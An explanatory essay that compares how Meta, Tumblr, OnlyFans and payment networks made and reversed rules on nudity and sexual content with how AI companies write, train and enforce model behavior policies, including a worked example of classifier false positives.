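# What social media's reversals on sexual and self-harm content suggest for AI behavior policies

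## How content rules work on platforms and in AI models

Social media and AI companies both set rules on sexual content and self-harm content. Self-harm content is material that shows, describes or encourages self-injury, suicide or disordered eating, including people's accounts of their own experience. A content policy is a company's written rule on what users may post or what its AI model may produce. Companies edit these policies often and occasionally reverse one. A reversal undoes an earlier policy or sharply changes its direction, by either loosening or tightening the rule. For example, Tumblr, a blogging site, banned most nudity in 2018 and later allowed some of it again. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an adult mode and then shelved it.

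Pressure to reverse a rule often comes from outside the company, as when a regulator opens an inquiry, a death draws public anger, or a gatekeeper objects. A gatekeeper is an outside company that the service cannot operate without, such as an app store or a card network. AI companies now face the same kinds of pressure, but social media has a much longer record to learn from. OpenAI first published its rules for model behavior in May 2024, with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), several years after Facebook's nudity rule. How far social media's record applies to AI depends on how each kind of company turns a written rule into a decision about a particular post or request.

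### From rule to removal on a platform

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes its rules as the Community Standards and gives the people who apply them a longer set of internal instructions. It scans what users post with classifiers, software that sorts text, images or accounts into categories such as "explicit" or "under 18". Some of its automated systems only flag a post for a human reviewer, while others remove the post automatically, as Meta explained in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. Users can also report posts. Someone whose post is removed can usually appeal to Meta, and then to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its decisions. Meta can also disable a whole account, and in June 2026 the Board raised "due process concerns" about how it does so, as Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning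 accounts are baffling*.

Two Instagram posts went through nearly all of these steps, and Meta still made the wrong decision on both. A US couple who identify as transgender and non-binary posted photographs of themselves in 2021 and 2022, bare-chested but with their nipples covered, to raise money for one partner's top surgery (an operation that creates a flatter chest). The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) describes how Meta handled the first post. An automated system rated it unlikely to break the rules, and Meta closed the alert. Three users then reported it, and human reviewers cleared it. A fourth report went to another reviewer, who removed the post as sexual solicitation. The couple appealed and lost. Meta called the removal an error only after the Board took up the case.

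The Board traced part of the problem to a gap between the public rule and the reviewers' instructions. The public rule banned offers of something sexual, but the instructions were broader. Under them, a link to a fundraising page could count as an offer, and a breast covered by hands or tape counted as a suggestive pose. The Board also pointed out that repeated reports raise the odds of a mistake. If each reviewer wrongly removes a permitted post 5% of the time, and reviewers err independently, a post reviewed four times has about a 19% chance of being removed.

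People are doing less of this reviewing. In *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), heise online cited a Financial Times report that large language models had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten tasks for certain content types by the end of the year. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta wrote that it is changing only how it enforces its rules, and that people will still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

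Users may notice a change in enforcement more than a change in the written policy. Meta's policy had not changed, but for a short time in late 2025 a software bug more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed, as the company disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### From rule to refusal in an AI model

An AI company's written rules come in two parts. A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a published document stating how the company wants its model to behave. A usage policy states what people may do with the product. The division matters when a user lies. In a 2024 example, OpenAI wanted its model to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to watch for. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper and get the same answer. OpenAI treated that as misuse by the person rather than bad behavior by the model, and reserved the right to act against the person's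 account.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule prohibits the model from helping someone make a bomb. A default discourages it from insulting people, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. A platform's nudity rule is mostly the same for everyone, whereas an AI default can lead to different answers in two products that run on the same model.

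Training has to instill the behavior that the specification describes. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use the document as guidance for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. The trained model may still not follow the specification. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so a new rule may appear in it before any model follows it. Training can also teach something that contradicts the text, and no training process covers every situation users will bring. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

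Other controls operate outside the model. A company can run one classifier on the user's request before the model answers and another on the answer before the user reads it. It can also monitor use over time and warn or ban accounts. A user who gets a refusal seldom knows whether the trained model declined or a filter blocked the exchange, and a company can loosen one without changing the other.

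### What differs, and what to ask of each case

A platform hosts material that other people made. A post exists before the company judges it, strangers can see and report it, and its author can notice when it disappears. An AI model produces the material itself, on request, usually in a conversation that nobody else sees. The company is therefore closer to an author than a host, and it has much less evidence of its mistakes. Meta can count the posts it restored after an appeal, but when a model wrongly refuses a question, there is nothing to restore, and the user may rephrase the question or close the window. An AI company has to run tests to find such errors, and OpenAI released a set of test scenarios for this purpose alongside its 2026 account of the Model Spec.

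The other large difference is speed. A platform that changes a rule has to sort through years of old posts and retrain a large workforce, whereas an updated AI model behaves differently for all its users at once, including those who had come to depend on the old behavior. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download them, then run and alter them outside the developer's control, so a later change of policy does not reach those copies.

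Three questions apply to every case, whether it involves a platform or an AI model. The first is about stability, meaning how long a rule lasts before the company reverses it and what triggers the reversal. The second is about legitimate material that the company blocks by mistake. This is called over-removal when a platform removes posts that its own rules allow, and over-refusal when an AI model refuses requests that its company's rules allow. A strict rule that the company applies accurately produces neither, even if someone thinks the rule should be looser. The third is about displacement, the movement of users or activity to another service, or to another part of the same one, after a restriction.

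### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

Over-removal happens partly because permitted posts far outnumber banned ones. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, 5% of them explicit, to a platform that bans explicit posts. The platform uses a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both explicit and permitted posts. It removes 47,500 of the 50,000 explicit posts. It also wrongly removes 5% of the 950,000 permitted posts, which is another 47,500, so half of the posts it removes should have stayed up.

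The classifier has not malfunctioned. Permitted posts outnumber explicit ones by nineteen to one, so a small error rate on the large group yields as many removals as a high success rate on the small one. The rarer the banned material, the worse this gets:

| Share of posts that are explicit | Explicit posts removed | Permitted posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
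| 5% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 40,000 | 17% |

More of the images a classifier flags as explicit will be harmless on a site for knitting patterns than on a site full of pornography, as a share of all those it flags, even if the software is the same. That share also rises when users who post explicit images leave a platform after a ban. Bad technology therefore may not fully explain why Tumblr's classifier flagged many harmless images in 2018. The same applies to a filter on requests to an AI model. If very few people who ask about suicide methods intend to misuse the answer, a filter that is 95% accurate at spotting them will mostly stop other people.

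Real systems have to do far better than 95%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. With explicit posts that rare, the imaginary classifier would be wrong in more than 98% of its removals. Yet Meta reports that about 91% of its removals on Facebook, and 92% on Instagram, were correct. To reach 91% at that prevalence, a classifier that catches 95% of explicit posts could wrongly remove only about 75 of every million permitted posts. This calculation is only a rough guide to how low the error rate on permitted posts has to be, because prevalence reflects what people still saw after Meta's removals, and the 91% covers all of Meta's policies.

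It also shows how much an error rate depends on the denominator. In the 5% example, the mistaken removals are half of all removals but less than 5% of all posts. Meta has published its results both ways. It said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content in a quarter, but that was a share of hundreds of billions of posts, and 0.1% of even one hundred billion is a hundred million. The overall rate also reveals little about nudity. Meta notes in *False Positive Volume* that platform-wide precision mostly reflects the areas with the most enforcement, and spam alone accounts for hundreds of millions of actions on Facebook each quarter. The Oversight Board's 2023 decision reports a narrower figure. When users appealed removals under Instagram's nudity rule between April and June 2022, Meta restored the post 21% of the time. This figure covers only appealed removals, and people with a good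 case are presumably more likely to appeal.

### A rule that lasted

A collection of policy reversals makes content rules look less stable than they are, because it leaves out the rules that were never reversed. It can show what tends to trigger a reversal and what happens to users afterwards, but not how often rules are reversed. Adding a single long-lived rule does not fix this, though it offers something to compare the reversals with.

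Meta's ban on nudity is a good candidate for a stable rule. It has stood for nearly eight years, possibly longer. Facebook already had a section called "Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity" by December 2018, according to a PC Mag article quoted by Reason (2018). In 2023 Meta wrote, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, that it had updated the policy more than 13 times in five years. Those edits mostly changed the exceptions. An early version in the change log of Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* bans uncovered female nipples except in breastfeeding, childbirth, health and protest, and bans visible genitalia without exception. Later versions also allow genitalia in pictures of childbirth or medical examination. Meta then added warning labels and adults-only limits as a middle course between removing a picture and leaving it alone.

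Platforms sometimes removed posts that were covered by an exception in their rules. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink image to Instagram as part of a national breast cancer campaign, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed nipples. The rules expressly allowed this, but a classifier removed the post. Meta, then called Facebook, restored it in December, after the Oversight Board had selected the case. The campaign month was over by then, which the Board called irreversible harm in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. The Board blamed the software's failure to recognize the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta disputed this, replying that its classifier did take text into account, but that people also wrote "breast cancer" on banned images to evade it, and that genuine awareness posts were so rare that the software had few examples to learn from.

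Meta's explanation is plausible, and it points to a general weakness of exceptions, which is that the posts they protect are often the kind that appeared least in a classifier's training data. Meta improved its detection of breast cancer context in July 2021. It reported in *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* that in one 30-day period of 2023, the change sent 2,500 additional posts to human reviewers that its systems would previously have removed. According to the Oversight Board's tracking of its own advice, Meta declined another recommendation, to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity removals, after assessing its feasibility.

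The bare-chests decision of January 2023 went further and challenged the ban on female nipples itself. The Board considered the ban unworkable because reviewers had to quickly judge a stranger's sex, gender identity and, in some cases, the extent of their surgical scars. It advised Meta to rebuild the policy on clear criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender. Some members wanted a rule that made no distinction between men and women, while others doubted that Meta could control non-consensual intimate images without one. Mayworm, Albert and Haimson (2024), in *Misgendered During Moderation*, analyzed 83 of the public comments that the Board received and found that some critics wanted clearer wording while others wanted the gender distinction removed.

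The Board can order Meta to restore a post but can only advise on policy. Meta marked the recommendation as "implementing in part" and committed to an internal review instead of the full human rights assessment the Board had requested. It argued that allowing all nudity would make it easier to spread intimate images without consent, and that women and non-binary people could suffer most. That is a serious argument, but the Board had already noted that Meta has a separate policy against such images and could strengthen it.

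As of October 2026, Meta still prohibits visible female nipples in photographs and digital images, except in the context of breastfeeding or protest. It allows medical images, including those of mastectomies, behind a warning label. Images of gender confirmation surgery carry a label and an age limit of 18, as does nudity in images of famine, genocide and war crimes.

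## Tumblr's 2018 ban and partial return of nudity

Unlike Meta, Tumblr has changed direction on nudity twice. The site hosted sexual images of nearly every kind from its founding in 2007 until December 2018, when it banned most nudity and all images of sex. In November 2022, under a different owner, it allowed nudity again but kept the ban on explicit sex.

### Eleven permissive years and two weeks' notice

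Accounts differ on how Tumblr worded its original policy. Gizmodo gives the written rule as "Go nuts, show nuts", but Pettis (2020) writes in the master's thesis *The Tumblr Porn Ban* that for most of Tumblr's history its guidelines did not specifically mention nudity or sexuality. In a 2012 interview that Pettis quotes, Karp called Tumblr "an excellent platform for porn" and said he was not into moderating it.

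A ban on pornography would affect few Tumblr users' own posts but change what many of them saw. *Tumblr to Ban 'Adult Content.' Some Users Aren't Happy* (Stampler, 2018) summarizes 2016 research which found that less than 1% of Tumblr's 130 million users posted pornography, while about 22% viewed it and 28% came across it unintentionally. PhoneArena cites a 2013 estimate that adult material accounted for 16.6% of the site's traffic.

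Yahoo bought Tumblr in 2013. Verizon, the US telecoms company, then bought Yahoo and in 2017 moved the old Yahoo properties into a subsidiary called Oath (SiliconANGLE, 2018). In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr's app from its App Store because users had posted images of child sexual abuse. SiliconANGLE dates the removal to November 20, but it may have happened slightly earlier, since Tumblr was already telling users about its "zero tolerance policy" on November 19. On December 3 Tumblr's chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, announced that the site would ban adult content from December 17.

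The new rule banned photographs, videos and GIFs of real human genitals or "female-presenting nipples", and any depiction of a sex act, including drawings. Like Meta's rule, it had exceptions. Tumblr still allowed written erotica, nipples in pictures of breastfeeding, childbirth and surgery, and nudity in art and in political or newsworthy posts. People ridiculed the phrase "female-presenting nipples", and the blog post *Is a family-friendly Tumblr possible?* raised the serious question of whether it would apply to a trans man who still had breasts. Reviewers at Meta faced the same problem of judging a stranger's gender from a photograph.

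### Apple, advertisers and the law

Tumblr never fully explained the ban. In the announcement, D'Onofrio wrote that the company had spent "several months" thinking about its future and that more people would feel comfortable on a site without adult content. He did not mention Apple or advertisers. He also asked readers not to confuse the new policy with Tumblr's existing ban on child abuse images.

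Many observers blamed Apple anyway. When D'Onofrio announced the ban, the app had been missing from Apple's store for about two weeks. The digital rights group EFF noticed that the announcement used nearly the same words as a Tumblr spokesperson's earlier answer to a question about the removal. The writer Cory Doctorow called Apple's role "an open secret" in Pluralistic's *Porn on Tumblr is a complicated subject* (2022).

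Apple had the power to force a change. Matt Mullenweg runs Automattic, which has owned Tumblr since 2019. In remarks that Pluralistic quotes, he said mobile apps brought in 40% of Tumblr's sign-ups and 85% of its page views, and that a permanent ban from the App Store would probably force the service to close. The blogger John Gruber, quoted in *Tumblr vs. the App Store* (2021), pointed out that iPhone users can find all the pornography they want on the web, but that is little help to a company that gets most of its page views through an app.

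Pressure from Apple doesn't fully explain the ban, though. Apple's reported complaint concerned child abuse images, which Tumblr already prohibited, and EFF argued that Tumblr should have hired people to enforce its existing rule. Twitter and Reddit also hosted plenty of pornography and kept their apps in the store. Mullenweg guessed that they were too big to block and that Apple made an example of Tumblr. Another possible explanation is that a general ban made the illegal images easier to deal with. When a site bans all nudity, moderators can remove a nude photograph without having to judge whether the person in it is an adult.

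Advertising is a better explanation for why the ban was so broad. The Spectator's *Can social media be sex-positive?* reports that Tumblr earns most of its money from advertisers, and quotes Susanna Paasonen, an expert on sexual platforms at the University of Turku, saying that McDonald's doesn't want its products to appear beside explicit sex. Statista reported that when traffic fell in early 2019, a Tumblr spokesperson defended the ban as "a strategic decision for the business" that would help it grow "among more types of users". Pettis also attributes the ban to commercial pressure, arguing that Tumblr could remain a queer space only while that was profitable. All of this evidence is circumstantial, and a company that mainly needed to satisfy Apple might have made much the same public statements.

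EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* and Techdirt's *Tumblr's New 'No Sex' Rules Show The Problems Of FOSTA* also pointed to the 2018 US sex-trafficking law, which made platforms liable for some user posts connected with prostitution. The law may have made Tumblr more cautious, but it doesn't explain the ban well, because Tumblr prohibited a lot of nudity that had nothing to do with selling sex. Indonesia had also blocked Tumblr that year over pornography. EFF thought some combination of these pressures was the most likely cause.

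My reading of this evidence would be too strong if it picked a single culprit, but the pieces do fit together.

Tumblr's owners probably already wanted a site that advertisers would like, and losing the app probably determined when they introduced the ban. Tumblr gave two weeks' notice and used a classifier that could not recognize the company's own sample images, which suggests that it was working to a deadline.

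### What the classifier flagged and what it missed

Tumblr relied on a classifier to find adult images and on people to train and check it. D'Onofrio warned that "there will be mistakes", and they began almost immediately. Tumblr published a selection of images that the new rule allowed, and its own filter blocked the post, according to Pluralistic. The filter also blocked Doctorow's picture of a hand producing a fingerprint, and then his post complaining about it. EFF found that Tumblr had flagged Pomeranian puppies, raw chicken and selfies of fully clothed people. In 2019 the filter blocked the news that Automattic was buying Tumblr.

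According to EFF, Tumblr's filter flagged posts by Sarah Burstein, a law professor who runs a Tumblr blog about design patents. The posts showed a boot-scrubbing device, a tire, a hanger, troll socks and an inflatable flamingo, nearly all in black-and-white line drawings. The rule covered drawings only if they showed a sex act, so it clearly did not apply to these, and clearer wording would not have prevented the mistakes.

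Other errors affected LGBTQ content, even though Tumblr had said that LGBTQ conversations and pictures of gender-confirmation surgery were "actively encouraged", according to Global Dating Insights. The wrongly flagged posts that EFF listed included a selfie with the word "lesbian", a video game character on a pride flag, and someone talking about a death in the family from AIDS. An earlier filter, Safe Mode, had caused a similar problem. According to PhoneArena's *Tumblr rolls out post filter that accidentally hides LGBTQ+ content, apologizes*, some LGBTQ bloggers had marked their whole blogs as adult out of courtesy to other users, and Safe Mode then hid every post on those blogs, however innocent.

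Users shared the most absurd examples under the hashtag #TooSexyforTumblr. They are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes the classifier made, but not of how often it made them. Even an accurate classifier will flag many harmless images when most posts are harmless, but Tumblr's was probably not very accurate, since it flagged page after page of patent drawings.

There is less evidence about what the filter missed. A writer for The Mary Sue kept receiving friend requests from porn bots, automated accounts that promote pornography, while the filter flagged fan art of two Marvel characters that the writer had reblogged. Mullenweg was still criticizing porn bots in March 2022. This is unsurprising because spammers, unlike someone posting a drawing of a hanger, have good reason to keep altering images until they get past a filter.

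Tumblr emailed users when it flagged their posts, and they could appeal. After Automattic bought the site, it replaced the classifier and had human reviewers make the final decision on appeals, according to Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement*. New York City's Commission on Human Rights had opened an investigation in December 2018, after reports that the ban would affect LGBTQ users most, and it settled with Tumblr in January 2022.

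The settlement gave Tumblr 180 days to hire an expert on sexual orientation and gender identity and to train its moderators. Tumblr also had to hire someone to test whether its software was more likely to flag LGBTQ content, and to re-examine 3,000 removals that users had successfully appealed. Robertson's *Tumblr is settling with NYC's human rights agency over alleged porn ban* called it one of the first agreements in which a regulator changed a social network's moderation because of alleged algorithmic bias. The Commission did not publish its evidence, so the settlement does not establish that the classifier was biased. The review of 3,000 removals left out users who lost an appeal, never filed one, or had already left the site. The settlement came more than three years after the errors, when Tumblr had a new owner and a new classifier.

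### Why 150 million visits are not 150 million people

After the ban, Tumblr's traffic fell 29% in two months, from 521 million visits in December 2018 to 437 million in January 2019 and 370 million in February, according to estimates by the analytics company SimilarWeb. Several news sites reported the drop as a loss of people rather than visits. The Independent's *Tumblr Porn Ban* put "one-fifth of users" in its headline, and i-D's *tumblr's users have called it quits* described a loss of over 150 million visitors. PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019) called the same figures page views, although one visit can include many pages.

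A visit is a single session on the site. Someone who opens Tumblr once a day makes about 30 visits a month, so the whole drop could have come from 5 million daily users leaving. It could also have come from 50 million people each visiting three fewer times a month, without anyone leaving. A loss of 150 million people is implausible, because the 2016 research put Tumblr's entire user base at 130 million. Even as a share of visits, one-fifth is too high for the first month, when visits fell 16%.

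February is also three days shorter than December and January, which makes its total look worse than it was:

| Month | Visits | Average visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 521 million | 16.8 million |
| January 2019 | 437 million | 14.1 million |
| February 2019 | 370 million | 13.2 million |

Average daily traffic fell by about 21% between December and February, with most of the decline occurring by January. The February decline, which PinkNews called "another dramatic drop", was about 6% by this measure.

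Given the timing, the ban probably explains much of the fall, but these figures cannot show how much. December is an awkward baseline because the ban was in force for only the second half of the month, and the announcement may have drawn extra visitors who wanted to protest or save their blogs. A proper estimate would also compare Tumblr's traffic with earlier winters and with similar sites. Statista describes the numbers as traffic to tumblr.com, so they may leave out app users, who Mullenweg said later accounted for most page views. The Mary Sue noted that an early report of the decline came from Plinner, a Hungarian competitor hoping to attract Tumblr's adult bloggers, although Plinner used SimilarWeb's figures.

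Tumblr's sale price is even weaker evidence. Yahoo bought Tumblr for $1.1 billion in 2013, and Automattic reportedly paid less than $20 million for it in August 2019, according to headlines collected on Fortune's *Tumblr* page. But the sales were six years apart, and Verizon wrote down its online media business as a whole by $4.6 billion, so Tumblr's own decisions don't explain all of its troubles.

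### Who left and what they objected to

The best clue to who left is a poll by CivicScience, which compared people who used Tumblr at least weekly in the last quarter of 2018 with those who did so in the first quarter of 2019. Use among LGBTQ people fell by more than half, while use among straight people did not change. Men's share of weekly users fell from about half to nearer 40%. If the number of women stayed the same, that would mean a third fewer men and about a sixth fewer users overall.

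CivicScience gave no sample size, and LGBTQ people who use Tumblr every week are a small group in any general poll, so the halving may be based on few respondents. The pattern still makes the ban a more likely cause, since an ordinary decline in Tumblr's popularity should have reduced use among straight people too. It also fits an estimate, cited by Pettis, that gay and bisexual people aged 18 to 34 had been four times as likely to use the site as heterosexual people of the same age.

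Researchers have mostly studied what users wrote about the ban. Sybert (2021), in *The demise of #NSFW*, examined 238 Tumblr posts and found that users objected to the rule, restated what they thought the community stood for, and disputed the owners' right to govern it. Sybert calls this "contested platform governance", a conflict over a platform's values and purpose as well as its policies, and suggests that such conflicts matter for a site's long-term survival.

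Pettis compared Tumblr's announcements with user posts collected by an automated tag search. He argues that the main issue was personal freedom, not pornography itself. The old policy had stood for that freedom even to people who never posted or looked at anything explicit, which would help explain why a ban that applied to so few people's posts angered so many. But both studies rely on people who cared enough to write about the ban on Tumblr, so they cannot represent users who left without comment or who welcomed the change. Neither study measures how many people left.

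Fans who wrote stories and drew art about films, books and games had been through something similar. About ten years earlier, a policy change at the blogging site LiveJournal had led fans to set up the Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit that runs the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. Five days after Tumblr's announcement, OTW (2018) said that it was generating over 7 million invitations for existing members to pass on, though this doesn't show how many people moved. Tumblr had banned images, which the archive could not host, so the archive was more useful to writers than to artists.

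The evidence of how the ban affected sex workers is mostly testimony, and how many lost an audience or an income is unknown. Doctorow, drawing on Ana Valens's memoir *Tumblr Porn*, described Tumblr before the ban as unusually respectful of them. Tumblr said that users could still document the lives of people in the sex industry, but this did not help anyone whose audience came for explicit pictures.

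### Why only nudity came back

Many users hoped that Automattic would lift the ban after buying Tumblr in 2019, but it kept the rule for three more years. Pressure from Apple continued even with the ban in place. In 2021 Tumblr had to start blocking a long list of hashtags, including "girl" and "submission", according to Platformer's *Twitter's other porn problem*.

In March 2022 Mullenweg told The Verge that Tumblr "can't be a place for porn" but that artists should have more freedom. His model was WordPress.com, another Automattic service, which allowed mature material but not explicit sex. That September, Tumblr introduced community labels that let users mark a post as mature or as involving addiction, violence or sexual themes so that others could filter it out. It allowed nudity again in November.

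Mullenweg had explained in September why the old policy would not return. The "casually porn-friendly era of the early internet is currently impossible", he wrote in a post quoted in *Tumblr boss says the internet has fundamentally changed its stance on pornography* (Griffin, 2022). Besides Apple, he cited the card companies, which he considered even more powerful because they could cut off payments to all of Automattic's services. He also thought it had become much harder to verify that everyone in a sexual image was an adult and had consented. He estimated that an adult social network would need at least $7 million a year per million daily users to cover hosting, moderation, legal compliance and development.

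Tumblr's chief executive had an obvious interest in blaming other companies for an unpopular rule, and Twitter and Reddit remain awkward counterexamples to his account. Still, Tumblr's next change was consistent with it. The site relaxed its rule on nudity, which it could do without becoming a pornography site again, and kept the ban on explicit sex.

Tumblr's *Community guidelines* still contained the November 2022 wording in May 2024, and it appears to be the rule in 2026. Nudity is "generally welcome", and Tumblr asks users to label it. The guidelines prohibit images of sexually explicit acts and images with "an overt focus on genitalia", including drawings and computer graphics, but make an exception for historically significant art of the kind found in mainstream museums. Blogs that focus on mature content may be unable to earn money through Tumblr because of its payment partners' policies.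 The guidelines no longer mention female-presenting nipples, so reviewers no longer have to judge whether nipples fit that description. Tumblr lifted its ban on ordinary nudity after just under four years but has kept its ban on explicit sex for almost eight.

Tumblr's moderation errors continued after it loosened its rule on nudity. In 2023 outside contractors wrongly applied mature labels to trans-related posts, according to Trans staff at Tumblr and Automattic's *A message from a few of the trans staff at Tumblr*. In March 2026 an automated system banned fewer than 200 accounts in one afternoon, many of them in error. Users told Bonifield (2026) that trans women seemed to be affected most (*An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked*). Automattic apologized, restored the wrongly banned accounts and switched the system off, but said there was no evidence that trans users were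 disproportionately affected.

The return of nudity did not revive Tumblr's growth either. The site missed its targets in 2023, and Automattic moved most of the staff who did not work on support, safety or moderation to other divisions. In October 2025 Mullenweg called the acquisition his biggest failure so far (Perez, 2025, *Automattic CEO calls Tumblr his 'biggest failure' so far*). People who left in 2018 had had four years to settle on other sites, and anyone who had come for explicit images still had no reason to return.

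## OnlyFans, itch.io and Civitai under pressure from payment companies

Tumblr's owner cited card companies as one reason for keeping explicit sex off the site. Sites that sell sexual material depend even more on these companies, because much of their income comes from card payments. Between 2020 and 2025, pressure from payment companies led Pornhub, OnlyFans, Steam, itch.io and Civitai to change their content rules or announce that they would. It is often unclear which payment company demanded a change, because a single purchase involves several.

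### How a payment company's rules reach a website

When someone uses a Mastercard to buy a game from itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, the site sends the card details to a payment processor, such as Stripe. The processor passes the charge to an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on behalf of merchants. That bank sends it to Mastercard, the card network, which asks the buyer's bank to approve it. The site needs the processor, the acquiring bank and the network to take the payment, and each of them can set content rules.

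Mastercard enforces its general rules on websites through acquiring banks, which it holds responsible for their merchants' compliance (Mastercard, 2025). Rule 5.12.7 prohibits any sale that is illegal or that Mastercard, in its "sole discretion", thinks may damage its goodwill. The rule also covers products that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", with images of nonconsensual sex among the examples. This resembles the American legal test for obscenity, except that Mastercard, not a court, makes the judgment.

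A bank that breaks the rule can owe $200,000 per merchant, or $2,500 a day if it can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. A bank earning a hypothetical 0.5% of a merchant's sales would need $40 million in sales to cover a $200,000 fine. Dropping a small adult site may therefore be cheaper than defending it, even if the site has probably done nothing wrong.

Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), an investigation can start with a complaint from a cardholder, an industry group or "other stakeholders". Once Mastercard opens a case, the bank usually has five business days to respond, and Mastercard may reduce the fine if the offending sales stopped within two. Only the bank can ask a senior Mastercard executive to review a fine, so the review is little help to a developer whose game the bank has misjudged.

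Processors' own rules can be stricter than the network's. Stripe's policy excludes pornography altogether, and by early 2024 it also mentioned AI-generated adult content. 404 Media reported at the time that Stripe was cutting off WishTender, a gift site used by dominatrixes, while still handling payments for two sites, including Civitai, where users made millions of AI-generated pornographic images.

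### Pornhub and Mastercard's 2021 requirements

In December 2020 Mastercard stopped its cards from working on Pornhub, and the same month Pornhub deleted the videos that unverified users had uploaded. Four months later Mastercard announced stricter requirements for adult sites in general. Patriquin (2021) connected them to the Pornhub controversy in *Mastercard now requires merchants to show ‘documented consent’ for adult content*. Verdeschi (2021) wrote for Mastercard in *Protecting our network, protecting you* that banks would have to certify that each seller of adult content could monitor, block and remove illegal material. The requirements took effect on October 15, 2021, according to *Mastercard Standards for Security Rules and Procedures Update* (2021), a notice to merchants from the payment processor CCBill.

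A site that lets users upload adult material must check each uploader's government identification and review everything before publication. The uploader must confirm that everyone shown is an adult and keep each person's written consent to appear, to the material's publication and, if the site allows downloads, to its download. A site with live video must be able to monitor it and cut it off.

Other requirements apply to all adult sites, whoever makes the material. Sites must resolve complaints within seven business days and must not allow search terms that suggest child abuse or nonconsensual acts. Anyone shown in a video can ask for its removal, and if the site disputes a claim that their consent is legally void, it must pay for a neutral body to decide. Sites must also send their bank a monthly report of flagged material and complaints. These procedures protect people who appear in a video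 without their consent, but performers have no similar appeal when a site rejects their lawful video.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2021), which campaigns against pornography, praised Mastercard for "listening to survivors". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the policy, and its *How Mastercard is Endangering Sex Workers* argues that the policy damages sex workers' livelihoods without making adult sites safer. It reports more than 16,000 supporters of the ACLU's campaign to end the policy. The ACLU of Delaware's *Mastercard* page adds that abusive images appear on all kinds of sites, while the requirements apply only to those with adult content. This is a good objection to the policy's narrow scope, but it doesn't show that checking identity and consent is useless where Mastercard requires it.

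The category also covers more than pornography sites. In *Mastercard Specialty Merchant Requirements drive Age Verification* (2021), the Age Verification Providers Association expected the policy to affect dating sites and social media that let users upload adult material. The association represents companies that sell age checks, so its members stood to gain.

Pornhub's deletion of unverified videos lasted, probably in part because Mastercard soon required verified uploaders at every adult site that took its cards. Reversing the deletion would have made it harder for Pornhub to get card payments again. Deleting the videos did not restore those payments, however. In August 2022, Mastercard told banks to cut off TrafficJunky as well, because TrafficJunky's advertising revenue appeared to fund Pornhub indirectly. Mastercard described this as further enforcement of its 2020 decision (Mastercard,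 2022).

### OnlyFans and the six-day ban

On August 19, 2021, OnlyFans, a British site where subscribers pay creators directly, announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from October 1. It reversed the decision before the ban took effect. According to Behr, in *OnlyFans Suspends Ban After CEO Blames Pressure From Banks*, the ban would have covered real and simulated sex acts and graphic images of genitals, but not other nudity. Tumblr drew a similar line when it allowed nudity again in 2022. But explicit material had helped make OnlyFans popular, and many of its creators earned their living from it.

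Associated Press' *OnlyFans reverses explicit content ban after outcry* (2021) reported that OnlyFans said the new rules were necessary to meet the requirements of banks and payment processors. Its founder, Tim Stokely, then told the Financial Times that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of New York Mellon and Metro Bank had left the company with "no choice". All three banks declined to comment, according to PinkNews' *OnlyFans U-turns on ‘explicit content’ ban amid fierce backlash* (2021).

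Stokely blamed the banks for the planned ban. REVOLT (2021) reported his claim that they had cut off the company's ability to pay its creators. By his account in Newser's *OnlyFans Secures 'Assurances,' Suspends Its Content Ban* (2021), the company paid over $300 million at a time to more than 1 million people. A site that satisfies every card network can still fail if no bank will send its creators their earnings. Mastercard's new requirements were due to start two weeks after the planned ban, so they may have added to the pressure.

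On August 25 OnlyFans suspended the ban. *OnlyFans reverses explicit content ban after outcry* (Arbel, 2021) reports that the company said "banking partners' assurances" had made the ban unnecessary and declined to answer further questions. It did not say which banks had given the assurances or what they had promised. The three banks may have relented, or others may have taken over the work. OnlyFans may also have overestimated the original threat. Creators and advocates for sex workers had protested all week, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the protests had influenced any bank.

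OnlyFans still lost some trust because of the announcement. Sex workers told Fortune (2021) that they doubted the company's sincerity, and REVOLT reported that many users had said they would leave. These statements don't establish how many creators moved or lost subscribers during the six days. Creators had a reason to stay cautious because the company had only "suspended" the ban.

### What Steam and itch.io removed in July 2025

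Four years later, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout deliberately used the payment chain. The group, which opposes the sexualization of girls and the objectification of women, had spent months protesting against *No Mercy*, which it called a "rape simulation game". According to Reason, the group claimed in July 2025 to have found hundreds of other games featuring rape, incest and child sexual abuse on itch.io and Steam, a much larger store for PC games.

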